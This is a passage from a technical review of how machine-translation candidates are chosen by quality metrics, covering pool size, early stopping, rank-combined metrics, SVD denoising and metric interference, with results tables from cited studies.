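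*Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* included no human evaluation and acknowledges that this made overfitting harder to assess. The ranking of the reranking metrics also depended on what was used to score the chosen translations. SLIDE and CometKiwi did best when scored by BLEURT or COMET-22, and the prompted language model did best when scored by another prompted language model, GPT-4.1-mini.

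### Which sentences benefit from more candidates?

Sentences differ widely in how their scores change as the pool grows, and average curves don't show this. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, used epsilon sampling to draw 1,024 translations for each of 960 English sentences, with four small translation models and Spanish, Russian and German as target languages. They repeatedly drew smaller pools from these samples to estimate how each sentence's COMET-22 score changed with pool size. For the translation model TowerPlus-2B, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates, while many others were still improving.

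Enlarging the pool made some translations worse, even though the average score rose. When the model Qwen3-8B translated into Russian and the translations were selected with CometKiwi, going from 8 to 256 candidates raised the average COMET-22 score by 0.01. The half of the sentences with the largest gains rose by an average of 0.04, so the other half fell by an average of about 0.02. COMET-22 is not a strict test of these selections, because its training data overlap heavily with CometKiwi's.

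Losses like these don't require any special flaw in the metric. In the normal model with r = 0.3, the same increase in pool size produces a worse choice for more than a third of sentences, even though the average improves. The new choice scores higher than the old one, but the score only weakly predicts quality.

For MBR decoding, the best predictor of further gains was the diversity of the existing pool, measured by how low the candidates score on COMET-22 when compared with one another. *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* (2025), by Kamigaito and colleagues, makes diversity central to a theoretical account of MBR decoding. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues also cite *Reranking Laws for Language Generation* (2024), by Farinhas, Li and Martins, for the principle that a larger pool can improve the result by adding better translations.

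The normal model partly supports both ideas. If a pool's scores and quality vary twice as much and r stays the same, the metric gain and the real gain both double. But r may change. In Freitag and colleagues' temperature test, more diverse pools usually led to higher BLEURT scores but more errors. Diversity is therefore a better predictor of how much the metric score can rise than of how much the translations will improve.

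The 2026 study's own results contain some evidence of this problem. The translation model's uncertainty about each next token helped predict which sentences would gain most from MBR decoding. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the correlation between uncertainty and gain was 0.49 when COMET-22 was both the utility metric and the judge, but only 0.27 when a compact version of XCOMET was the judge. Part of a sentence's apparent potential to improve was therefore only potential to score higher on COMET-22. The study had no human ratings with which to measure how large that part was.

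### Stopping early

If most sentences need few candidates, a system can save time by not generating the rest. In *Quit While You're Ahead*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose a method called QUIT, which generates eight candidates at a time and tracks the best score. It stops when that score has changed by no more than 0.001 over a set number of batches, or when it reaches 512 candidates. With that number set to eight batches, QUIT made QE reranking about 4 times as fast and MBR decoding about 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast. Almost all of the time saved came from generating fewer candidates.

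Longer windows mean larger pools, so the experiments also show what happens as pools grow. Chen and colleagues tested three translation models on WMT 2024 and WMT 2025, which together cover 19 language pairs. The table averages the six combinations for QE reranking with CometKiwi. GEMBA-MQM is a language model prompted to mark errors in the manner of MQM. Lower is better for GEMBA-MQM and MetricX:

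| Average pool size | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX | chrF++ | GEMBA-MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.779 | 0.668 | 5.72 | 40.5 | 7.23 |
| 133 | 0.785 | 0.672 | 5.62 | 40.3 | 7.16 |
| 281 | 0.790 | 0.675 | 5.54 | 40.1 | 7.15 |
| 512 | 0.793 | 0.676 | 5.50 | 39.7 | 7.22 |

At every step, the utility metric, XCOMET and MetricX improve while chrF++ falls. GEMBA-MQM improves at first, then loses almost all of that gain. The differences are small, and an average over such varied models can hide large differences between them.

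The clearest decline was for Hy-MT2, the highest-scoring translation model, on WMT 2024. Going from the shortest of these windows to all 512 candidates raised its CometKiwi score from 0.829 to 0.837, but its GEMBA-MQM penalty rose from 2.03 to 2.37 and its chrF++ score fell from 48.8 to 47.7. For Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the three models, the penalty on the same test set fell from 8.10 to 7.91, although it was slightly lower with the longest window than with all 512 candidates. A weak translator may gain more from a large pool because its typical sample is so much worse than its best one.

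Chen and colleagues treat these results mainly as a sign that QUIT preserves quality while saving time. The results are also the best evidence that QE reranking can overfit more as the pool grows, because the same metric selected translations from pools of different sizes and a very different kind of metric, Gemma 4, scored them. But Gemma 4 is also an automatic system, and no people rated any of the translations. QUIT also gives some sentences more candidates than others, so these aren't quite the results that fixed pools of 59 or 133 would produce.

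MBR decoding showed no such decline. With COMET-22 as the utility metric, increasing the average pool size from 133 to 512 candidates reduced the GEMBA-MQM penalty from 7.11 to 6.98, and chrF++ stayed about the same. For Hy-MT2 on WMT 2024, the penalty hardly changed. This fits the idea that other samples protect MBR decoding from odd candidates, though MBR decoding and QE reranking used different metrics here too.

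Chen and colleagues' sampling method may also have made QE reranking look worse. They used plain sampling at a temperature of 1.2, so each extra batch probably added more of the strange translations that a QE metric is liable to overrate. With epsilon sampling, a pool of 512 might do less damage or none at all.

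## Does choosing by metric still help when the translator is a large language model?

Most of the human evaluations that favored choosing translations by metric tested models trained only to translate. A 2024 study suggests that selection works differently for large language models, which often translate very well. Choosing with a single metric generally brought no improvement over greedy search and sometimes made the translations worse, but choosing with a varied set of metrics improved them.

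Geza Kovacs, Daniel Deutsch and Markus Freitag of Google describe the study in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. Freitag also worked on the earlier Google studies in which people preferred translations chosen with BLEURT, so the new result is hard to attribute to a rival group's scepticism.

The researchers gave Gemini 1.0 Pro, one of Google's first Gemini models, five example translations and drew 128 epsilon samples for each source segment in 14 language pairs. Four paired English with German or Chinese, and ten went from English into other languages, such as Swahili, Tamil and Hungarian. The researchers then chose among the samples with 17 metrics, using twelve for MBR decoding and five for QE reranking. Three of the metrics were versions of COMET for African or Indian languages, used only for those languages.

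### What the metrics showed

Each reference-based metric gave its best average score to the translations that it had been used to choose. The same is true of the QE metrics, but only because QE reranking picks the highest score by definition. These are some of the averages over all 14 pairs, with XCOMET in its larger version. Lower is better for MetricX and higher is better for the rest:

| Translation chosen by | MetricX | XCOMET | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF | Sentence BLEU |
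|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.656 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
| QE reranking with MetricX-QE | 0.899 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 49.3 | 17.6 |
| MBR with XCOMET | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 | 18.5 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 | 23.2 |
| MBR with chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 | 25.8 |

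Choosing by MetricX cut the MetricX penalty by more than half and raised the XCOMET score by 3.2 points, but sentence BLEU dropped from 26.4 to 18.1. Translations also tended to score well on metrics similar to the one used to choose them. Those chosen with MetricX-QE scored well on MetricX, and those chosen with CometKiwi or the smaller version of XCOMET scored well on XCOMET.

According to the paper's summary, neural metrics score each other's choices above greedy search, while lexical metrics score them below it. That is roughly right, but two neural metrics, COMET-22 and BLEURT, gave slightly lower scores to the translations chosen with MetricX, MetricX-QE or XCOMET than to the greedy ones. A developer checking the MetricX choices would have seen a clear improvement with XCOMET but a small decline with BLEURT.

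### What people thought

For six of the language pairs, raters used MQM to mark errors in translations of 400 source segments per pair. The scores use Google's weights, so lower is better. The same rater scored every version of a given segment, so that differences in strictness between raters don't distort the comparison. In the table, an asterisk marks a significant difference from greedy search. "Regional COMET" means AfriCOMET for Swahili and Hausa and IndicCOMET for Hindi and Malayalam.

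| Translation chosen by | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Swahili | English–Hausa | English–Hindi | English–Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2.22 | 2.56 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.74 |
| MBR with MetricX | 2.38 | 3.15* | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| MetricX-QE | 2.32 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 2.60* |
| MBR with XCOMET | 2.74 | 3.04* | – | – | – | – |
| CometKiwi | 2.96* | 2.98 | – | – | – | – |
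| MBR with COMET-22 | 2.07 | 2.65 | – | – | – | – |
| MBR with regional COMET | – | – | 0.97 | 1.17 | 0.93 | 2.29* |
| AfriCOMET-QE | – | – | 1.44* | 1.29 | – | – |
| Human translator | 2.52 | 2.42 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.50* | 1.94 |

The table contains 24 comparisons between a single metric and greedy search. The metric's choices scored worse in 18 of them, and six of those drops were significant. They scored better in the other six, but never significantly. If selection made no difference, we'd expect about one significant result in 24, in either direction. The comparisons aren't independent, since they share the same greedy translations, but six significant drops and no significant improvements are hard to explain by chance.

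Translations chosen with MetricX-QE averaged 1.77 over the six pairs, significantly worse than the 1.52 for greedy search. But across the full test, MetricX, XCOMET and every version of CometKiwi gave them better scores than the greedy translations.

### "Not yet" or not in stock

One Chinese–English segment shows how a metric can pick a worse translation. In the previous sentence, the writer says that they phoned to ask whether an order had shipped. The segment itself means "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon". Here is what each method chose. The MQM column gives the penalty points from the rater. MetricX and MetricX-QE scores are also better when lower:

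| Chosen by | What the seller says | MQM | MetricX | MetricX-QE | XCOMET | CometKiwi | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | not yet | 1 | 0.659 | 0.88 | 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| MetricX and XCOMET | they don't have it in stock yet | 11 | 0.259 | 0.94 | 1.000 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| MetricX-QE | he hadn't shipped it | 0 | 0.438 | 0.49 | 0.997 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| CometKiwi | it was not ready yet | 0 | 0.264 | 0.67 | 0.998 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
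| Ten metrics combined | not yet | 2 | 0.608 | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Nothing in the source suggests that the item is out of stock. The rater gave this translation 10 penalty points for accuracy, as much as two major errors, and another for fluency. MetricX gave it the best score of the five, even when the translation was compared with the human reference. XCOMET scored all five between 0.997 and 1.000, so a difference of a thousandth was enough to put the false translation first.

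The Chinese sentence leaves out the verb after "not yet", so a reader needs the previous sentence to know what hasn't happened. The rater could see that sentence, but the metrics scored each segment separately. "They don't have it in stock yet" completes the thought naturally and reads better than "The seller said not yet".

CometKiwi and COMET-22 both gave the false translation the lowest score of the five, though COMET-22 gave a correct one the same score. A method that used both metrics alongside MetricX would therefore have been less likely to choose the false translation.

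### Combining metrics by rank

The remedy that the researchers propose is to let several metrics choose together. They can't simply add the scores, because the metrics use different scales. Instead they convert each metric's scores to ranks:

1. Score every candidate with every metric, using pseudo-references for the reference-based ones.
2. For each metric, rank the candidates from best to worst, starting at 0. With 128 candidates, the worst gets 127.
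3. Average each candidate's ranks over all the metrics.
4. Choose the candidate with the lowest average.

Here is an example with invented numbers, four candidates and three metrics. The third metric gives penalty points, so lower is better:

| Candidate | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 0.71 | 2.9 | 0, 3, 3 | 2.00 |
| B | 84 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
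| C | 83 | 0.82 | 1.4 | 2, 0, 1 | 1.00 |
| D | 70 | 0.74 | 2.0 | 3, 2, 2 | 2.33 |

B wins, although it comes first on only one metric. A scores far higher than B on metric 1 but ranks last on the other two. If we had added the raw scores and subtracted the penalty, A would have won with 95.8 points to B's 83.7, because metric 1 uses bigger numbers. With ranks, B would still win even if A scored 1,000 on metric 1, so a single metric that greatly overrates a bad candidate can't decide the result.

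But ranks also discard the size of real differences. Metric 2 gives B and C nearly the same score, yet B still loses a full place. Closely related metrics also get too much influence, because each one counts separately.

The researchers tried other ways of combining the ranks, such as taking a candidate's median or worst rank. They also tried the two-step method, which needs less compute. QE metrics reranked the 128 candidates and kept 32, and MBR decoding then chose among those.

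Raters evaluated four combinations on all six language pairs. The table shows the averages, broken down by type of error. "Other" covers style, terminology and local conventions such as date formats, and an asterisk again marks a significant difference from greedy search in the total:

| Translation chosen by | Total | Accuracy | Fluency | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
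| MBR with MetricX | 1.59 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| MetricX-QE | 1.77* | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| MetricX-QE, then MBR with MetricX | 1.53 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Average rank, ten metrics | 1.27* | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Average rank, without lexical metrics | 1.28* | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| QE filter, then MBR with several metrics | 1.27* | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Human translator | 1.80* | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

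Three of the four combinations clearly beat greedy search. Each reduced the penalty by about a sixth and scored better in all six language pairs, though the improvement was significant in only six of the 18 comparisons. The improvement was smallest for Chinese–English, where the three scored between 2.49 and 2.55 and greedy search scored 2.56.

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* says that the ten-metric version was the best for every pair except English–Hindi, but by the paper's own figures it was the best only for Swahili and Hausa. The totals don't favor any of the three over the others.

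The ten metrics were chosen because their licences allow commercial use, not for their quality, with the regional versions of COMET added where they applied. Four were lexical (BLEU, chrF, chrF++ and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference). Removing these four changed the result very little, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on mixing neural and lexical metrics. Raters judged an ensemble of all the available metrics only for German and Chinese. It scored better than greedy search in both, but not significantly.

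The fourth combination used only MetricX-QE and MetricX, two versions of the same metric, and did no better than greedy search. This fits the earlier point that averaging helps little when metrics share their errors. But this combination also used fewer metrics than the others, which might also explain the result.

The two-step method needs much less computation, which is a good reason to prefer it. The ten-metric version includes eight reference-based metrics, so it needs about 130,000 comparisons for 128 candidates, though half of those are lexical scores that take little compute. In the two-step version, the 32 remaining candidates need only 992 comparisons per metric if they also serve as the pseudo-references. With four metrics and the QE scores for the first step, the total is about 4,100, a quarter of what ordinary MBR decoding needs with a single metric.

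### Is Gemini too fluent to benefit?

The researchers suggest that earlier gains from selection came mainly from better fluency and style. Modern language models already write fluently, so selection has less to improve, and the benefit no longer outweighs the accuracy still lost by selecting with a single metric.

The ratings support part of this. Fluency errors account for only 0.29 of greedy search's 1.52 penalty points, so even perfect fluency would have helped only a little. Translations chosen by a single metric had a higher accuracy penalty than greedy search in 20 of the 24 comparisons, including all ten for German and Chinese. Choosing by MetricX lowered the "other" penalty by 0.13 points but raised the accuracy penalty by 0.18.

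But Gemini's translations could still be improved a lot. Using combined metrics to choose from the same 128 candidates gave more accurate translations than greedy decoding, so the candidate pools contained better translations that selection by a single metric had missed. The problem was therefore more that each metric alone was a poor guide to accuracy than that Gemini had no room to improve.

The account of the earlier gains is also doubtful, because in Google's first study, choosing with BLEURT reduced major omissions too, and those are errors of accuracy rather than fluency. The evidence that Gemini is a much stronger translator than the earlier models isn't decisive either. It rests on a comparison with human translations, which greedy search beat in five of the six pairs (all six, according to the paper's text). The researchers acknowledge that those human translations may have been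 poor.

They offer a more specific reason for the loss of accuracy. MetricX compares a candidate only with other candidates and never uses the source, so if many samples contain the same fluent but invented content, MBR decoding will favor it. This probably happens sometimes, but it can't be the main cause, because MetricX-QE and CometKiwi do use the source, and translations chosen with MetricX-QE had an even higher accuracy penalty than those chosen with MetricX.

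The type of text doesn't explain the result either. The test material included social media posts and speech transcripts, which are rare in the metrics' training data, so the researchers expected selection to do worse on these than on news, but it didn't. On English–German news, greedy search scored 1.95, and selecting with any of the five single metrics gave worse scores, from 1.99 to 3.74.

The choice of metric may also matter. The most favorable results in the earlier Google studies came from BLEURT, but no one rated the translations BLEURT chose in the Gemini study. The researchers concluded from the simulation described earlier that a different metric wouldn't have done much better. For English–German, however, BLEURT with pseudo-references tied for the highest agreement with the human scores of any individual metric, with a τ of 0.134, compared with 0.111 for XCOMET and 0.089 for MetricX.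 These values are all low, and the differences may be noise, but BLEURT might have done somewhat better for the language pair where it had done well before.

### How this fits with other studies

The Gemini result conflicts most directly with the earlier test by Tomani and colleagues, in which reranking with MetricX-QE significantly reduced the English–German penalty. In the Gemini study the penalty rose slightly, a difference that could easily be chance. The two studies used different translation models, but they also differed in texts, raters and pool size (1,024 in the earlier test, 128 in the Gemini study). Showing that a stronger translator is the reason would require applying the same metric to a weak and a strong model and having the same people rate the results of both. None of the studies discussed here did that with a large language model.

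The more recent English–Japanese ratings favored reranking with CometKiwi, but they compared it with a single random sample rather than greedy output, so they don't contradict the Gemini study.

Researchers who apply these methods to language models still tend to rely on older evidence. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2026) describe quality-aware decoding as proven to produce translations closer to human preferences, and *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) makes a similar claim. Both cite *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), which tested only conventional translation models, so it doesn't show that choosing translations with one metric improves the output of a strong language model.

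The Gemini study tested only one translation model, now several generations old, with one type of prompt, one sampling method and one pool size. Only one rater marked the errors in each translation, because the researchers couldn't afford more. Of the two main findings, the one for combined metrics is more secure, because three different combinations improved on greedy search in every language pair. It is less certain that a single metric would also fail with today's models.

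### Several versions of one metric

Combining metrics requires enough different ones, which may not exist for every language. *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* (Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) proposes getting some of this variety from a single metric by varying its learned parameters. For example, a developer could train the same metric several times and average the scores from the runs.

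Their argument uses a standard result about averages. Suppose that people would give a candidate a score of q, and that several estimates u₁, u₂ and so on have an average of ū. The estimates can come from different pseudo-references, different metrics or different versions of one metric. Then

(q − ū)² = average of (q − uⱼ)² − average of (ū − uⱼ)²

The left side is the squared error of the averaged score. The first term on the right, which Kamigaito and colleagues call bias, measures how far the individual estimates are from the human score. The second, which they call diversity, measures how far the estimates are from one another. The same formula applies to MBR decoding because it averages over pseudo-references. Kamigaito and colleagues then average each term over all the candidates in the pool.

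Suppose people would score a translation at 0.70, and three versions of a metric score it at 0.60, 0.80 and 0.85. The average is 0.75, so its squared error is 0.0025, which equals the bias term (0.0142) minus the diversity term (0.0117). The average is more accurate than any of the three scores because one is too low and two are too high. If all three versions had given 0.80, diversity would be zero and averaging would not have reduced the error.

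Disagreement isn't useful in itself, though. If the three scores were 0.45, 0.80 and 1.00, the average would still be 0.75. Both terms would be much larger, but the error would be the same. Kamigaito and colleagues prove that bias and diversity share a common component, so it is difficult to increase one without increasing the other. They also show that diversity disappears as the bias approaches zero, since estimates that are all correct must be equal.

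This suggests a limit to what repeated training can do. Averaging separate runs reduces their random errors, but it can't remove weaknesses that the runs share because they all learned from the same human ratings and started from the same pretrained language model.

Selection depends mostly on whether the metric overrates the winner relative to the other candidates, and the formula can hide this because it averages over the whole pool. The formula also counts errors that don't affect selection. If a metric scores every candidate 0.1 too high, the error grows, but the choice stays the same.

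Kamigaito and colleagues report that experiments in translation, summarisation and image captioning were consistent with their theory. However, they approximated the bias term, because measuring it directly would require people to evaluate each combination of pseudo-references and metrics. The experiments therefore don't show whether people would prefer the translations chosen by averaging versions of one metric.

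### Removing noise from the score matrix

Another approach keeps a single metric and tries to remove the noise from its scores. MBR decoding arranges these scores in a matrix, with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference, and chooses the candidate whose row has the highest average. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) assumes that real agreement between candidates follows a few broad patterns in this matrix, while the metric's quirks appear as irregular details.

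They separate the two with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique that writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u contains one number per candidate and each v one number per pseudo-reference. Multiplying them gives a whole matrix, and the weight σ says how strong that pattern is. The patterns come in order, with the strongest first. The method has four steps:

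1. Subtract the matrix's overall mean from every score and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Decompose the result with SVD.
3. Keep the first k patterns, where k is 1, 2 or 3, and discard the rest.
4. Add the remaining patterns together and choose the candidate with the highest row average.

The first step alone never changes the choice, because it treats every score in the matrix the same way. The strongest pattern accounted for 76.5% of the variation in the COMET matrices and 48.4% of that in the BLEU matrices.

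The researchers tested this on English–German with 256 epsilon samples from M2M100, a conventional translation model with 418 million parameters. Ordinary MBR decoding overfitted, as expected. Choosing with BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 7.4 points over unselected output and lowered BLEU by 1.4. To summarise the effect of SVD, they put six evaluation metrics on a common scale and averaged those that weren't used to choose. The table shows how this average changed from ordinary MBR decoding, with asterisks for significant improvements:

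| Utility metric | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | +0.210* | +0.124* | +0.063 |
| BERTScore | +0.086* | +0.039* | +0.060* |
| COMET | +0.010 | +0.032 | −0.003 |
| chrF | −0.116 | +0.060* | +0.014 |
| BLEU | −0.085 | −0.119 | −0.042 |

SVD clearly helped with BLEURT. At k = 1, the BLEURT score fell by 1.0 point, while BLEU rose by 0.56 and COMET by 0.11. SVD made little difference with COMET, one of the most common choices for MBR decoding, and with BLEU it worsened the scores on the other metrics. Soetedjo and colleagues' table supports only a modest benefit for some neural metrics, although they conclude that SVD consistently solves the problem.

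Soetedjo and colleagues didn't have people rate the translations. They argue that automatic metrics are enough because they aimed to reduce overfitting, not to produce translations that people prefer. But a smaller gap between metrics doesn't necessarily mean a better translation. Google's raters had preferred translations chosen with BLEURT even though their BLEU scores were much lower, so regaining some BLEU while lowering BLEURT could make translations worse.

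SVD also can't remove the most worrying errors, which are the consistent ones. If a metric overrates a candidate by the same amount against every pseudo-reference, that candidate's whole row of scores is too high. Constant shifts like this, up or down, form a simple pattern across the rows, which SVD tends to keep if it is strong enough. SVD can smooth out erratic scores, but if a metric consistently overrates fluent mistranslations, SVD can't distinguish those scores from high scores that are deserved.

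### Weighting both directions of comparison

The noisy-channel method that Sakai and colleagues published in July 2026 changes the selection rule more generally. Part of it, described earlier, is to swap the candidate and the pseudo-reference when computing the utility. The full rule multiplies four terms for each pair of a candidate h and a pseudo-reference r, and adds up the results over all the pseudo-references:

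ŷ = argmax Σ √[P(r | h)^α · P(h)^β · P(h | r)^γ · P(r)^δ]

These terms are utility scores that the researchers rescaled to behave like probabilities, not the translation model's own probabilities. P(h | r), for example, is the candidate's score against one pseudo-reference, divided by the sum of all candidates' scores against that pseudo-reference. P(r | h) is the same kind of share with the comparison reversed. P(r) is larger for pseudo-references that resemble many candidates, and P(h) is the corresponding term for the candidate. The exponents control how much each term counts. Setting γ and δ to 1 and the others to 0 gives the same choice as ordinary MBR decoding.

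The researchers tried nine values for each exponent, again using M2M100, on 12 combinations of language direction and test set. Giving more weight to P(r) steadily improved the results with BLEU and BERTScore, but the effect varied with chrF and COMET. Applying the best English–German weights from the 2022 test set to the 2023 test set raised chrF from 50.05 to 50.18.

That is a very small gain, and the researchers used chrF both to choose the translations and to score them. They wanted to understand MBR decoding and improve its results, not to prevent overfitting, and the experiment can't show whether the new weights reduce it. Weights tuned to raise the utility metric's score could even make overfitting worse. No one collected human ratings for this method either, so combining different metrics is the only change to the selection rule tested since 2024 that human ratings directly support.

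## Can a different metric reveal the overfitting?

Researchers often choose translations with one metric and judge them with another. After MBR decoding with COMET, a higher COMET score is weak evidence that the translations improved. A higher MetricX score is independent evidence only if the two metrics don't share errors. If both overrate the same translations, MetricX scores will rise along with COMET scores, whether or not people would notice any improvement.

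### How shared errors inflate the second score

The simple model from earlier, in which a metric's score is true quality plus an error, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the utility metric and the judging metric have errors of the same size, with a correlation of ρ. If the chosen translation scores x points above the pool's average on the utility metric, we should expect

true gain = x · σ²ₜ / (σ²ₜ + σ²ₑ)

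gain on the judging metric = x · (σ²ₜ + ρσ²ₑ) / (σ²ₜ + σ²ₑ)

If ρ is 0, the two gains are equal, so the judging metric is right on average even if it is often wrong about single translations. If ρ is 1, it shows the full gain of x and adds no information. Here are two invented cases:

| | Error variance ÷ quality variance | ρ | Correlation between the metrics | True gain | Gain on the judging metric |
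|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre metrics, shared errors | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50x | 0.75x |
| Better metrics, unrelated errors | 1/3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75x | 0.75x |

The judging metric shows the same gain in both cases, but in the top row it overstates the real gain by half. The correlation between the metrics is also the same in both cases, so a developer needs human ratings to determine which case applies.

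Neural metrics almost certainly share some errors, because they were trained on many of the same WMT ratings. COMET and the larger version of CometKiwi also start from versions of the same pretrained model, XLM-RoBERTa. Either the shared ratings or the shared model could cause several metrics to miss the same mistakes, such as wrong numbers.

### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference, or MINT. In an ordinary evaluation, a metric M scores the output h(x) of a translation system for a source x, usually with a reference r:

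score = M(x, h(x), r)

Interference occurs when the output itself depends on a metric M′, which is either M or a metric with related errors:

score = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

The interference is direct if M′ chooses among finished translations, as in reranking and MBR decoding. It is indirect if M′ influences the model's weights, for example when developers use it to select training data. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more. They tested both kinds on translation between English and German and between English and Chinese.

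To test indirect interference, they trained copies of Gemma-2B, a small language model, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. One copy got a random sample, and the others got the examples that CometKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX scored highest without a reference. For English–Chinese, each filtered model did best on the metric that had selected its data. But filtering generally improved scores across the metrics, and selecting with CometKiwi improved scores on all nine in all four language directions.

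Filtering the training data with a metric didn't always improve the model's score on that metric either. For German–English, filtering with MetricX worsened the MetricX penalty from 4.60 to 5.56.

MBR decoding caused much more disagreement. For this test, Pombal and colleagues used Tower-v2-7B, a language model that Unbabel had adapted for translation. They drew 20 epsilon samples per segment and compared the chosen translations with greedy search. These are the English–Chinese results, with lower scores being better for MetricX:

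| Translation chosen by | chrF | BLEU | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 | 1.42 |
| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 86.82 | 1.43 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
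| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 |

Choosing with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38 and lowered chrF from 43.23 to 39.75. A developer who followed the usual advice could have concluded that the translations had improved or that they had got worse, depending on which other metric they checked. The CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX scores improved, while BLEURT fell slightly and the lexical metrics fell sharply. In the other three language directions, choosing with COMET or BLEURT improved the scores on all the neural metrics, so checking a second neural metric would have given no reason to suspect overfitting.

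The size of the gain is suspicious too. MBR decoding raised the COMET score by 1.16, about 12 times the 0.10 gained by using greedy search with a version of Tower ten times as large. The same ratio was 2.5 when measured by MetricX and only 1.5 by XCOMET. MetricX and XCOMET seem to exaggerate the benefit of MBR decoding less than COMET does, but without human ratings it's impossible to tell whether they exaggerate it at all.

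With 50 candidates instead of 20, COMET rose further, to 88.72, and chrF recovered slightly, to 40.35. The larger pool didn't increase the disagreement between the two metrics, which fits the earlier evidence that MBR decoding handles large pools better than QE reranking.

### A third of the segments

Average scores don't show whether the metrics diverge on every translation or only on some, so Pombal and colleagues examined how the COMET and chrF scores of each English–Chinese segment changed. When they replaced the small Tower model with the large one, using greedy search for both, the two scores moved in the same direction for more than 70% of segments. When they switched the small model from greedy search to MBR decoding with COMET, the scores moved in the same direction for about 63% of segments, but for about 33%, COMET rose while chrF fell.

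A minority of segments thus accounted for the overall disagreement. Interference made disagreement lopsided, though not far more common. Even for segments whose chrF score hadn't changed, the COMET score rose by almost 2 points on average. According to earlier work by Kocmi and colleagues, when two ordinary systems differ by that much, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that this doesn't apply when COMET has chosen the translations.

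Choosing with BLEURT shifted COMET scores relative to chrF similarly but less strongly. Pombal and colleagues attribute this to the close correlation between BLEURT and COMET, which was 0.75 for translations of the same source. But their correlations don't fully support this explanation. COMET correlated more closely with chrF (0.67) than with XCOMET (0.62) or CometKiwi (0.56), yet choosing with COMET raised XCOMET and CometKiwi and lowered chrF. As in the two invented cases, a correlation on ordinary translations doesn't show which errors the metrics share.

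Comparing COMET with chrF also can't show which of them is distorted. If the new translations use different but equally good wording, the distorted metric is chrF. For a better test, the researchers used data from WMT 2024, where people had rated English–Chinese translations from GPT-4 and from the 70-billion-parameter Tower, which used MBR decoding with COMET. They compared both with four systems that they were sure hadn't used COMET. For each segment, they calculated how much higher or lower GPT-4 or Tower scored than each of the four, both on COMET and in the human ratings.

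The COMET scores again favored Tower more than the human ratings did. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with chrF, but GPT-4 and Tower are different models, so selection with COMET may not explain the whole difference.

### Language models as judges

A language model prompted to judge translations might seem more independent, since general-purpose models aren't trained mainly on WMT ratings. Pombal and colleagues tried two judges built on language models. Prometheus 2 evaluates many kinds of text, and InstructScore also explains its scores. They used each as the utility metric for Chinese–English and as a judge of the results. Higher is better in every column:

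| Translation chosen by | chrF | COMET-22 | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| MBR with Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| MBR with InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Each judge gave its highest score to the translations it had been used to choose, just as the other neural metrics did. Each also scored the other judge's choices above those from greedy search, while COMET scored them below. People didn't rate any of these translations, so we don't know whether COMET or the judges were more accurate. But the results do show that a language-model judge isn't neutral once developers have used it for selection.

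### The test at WMT 2024

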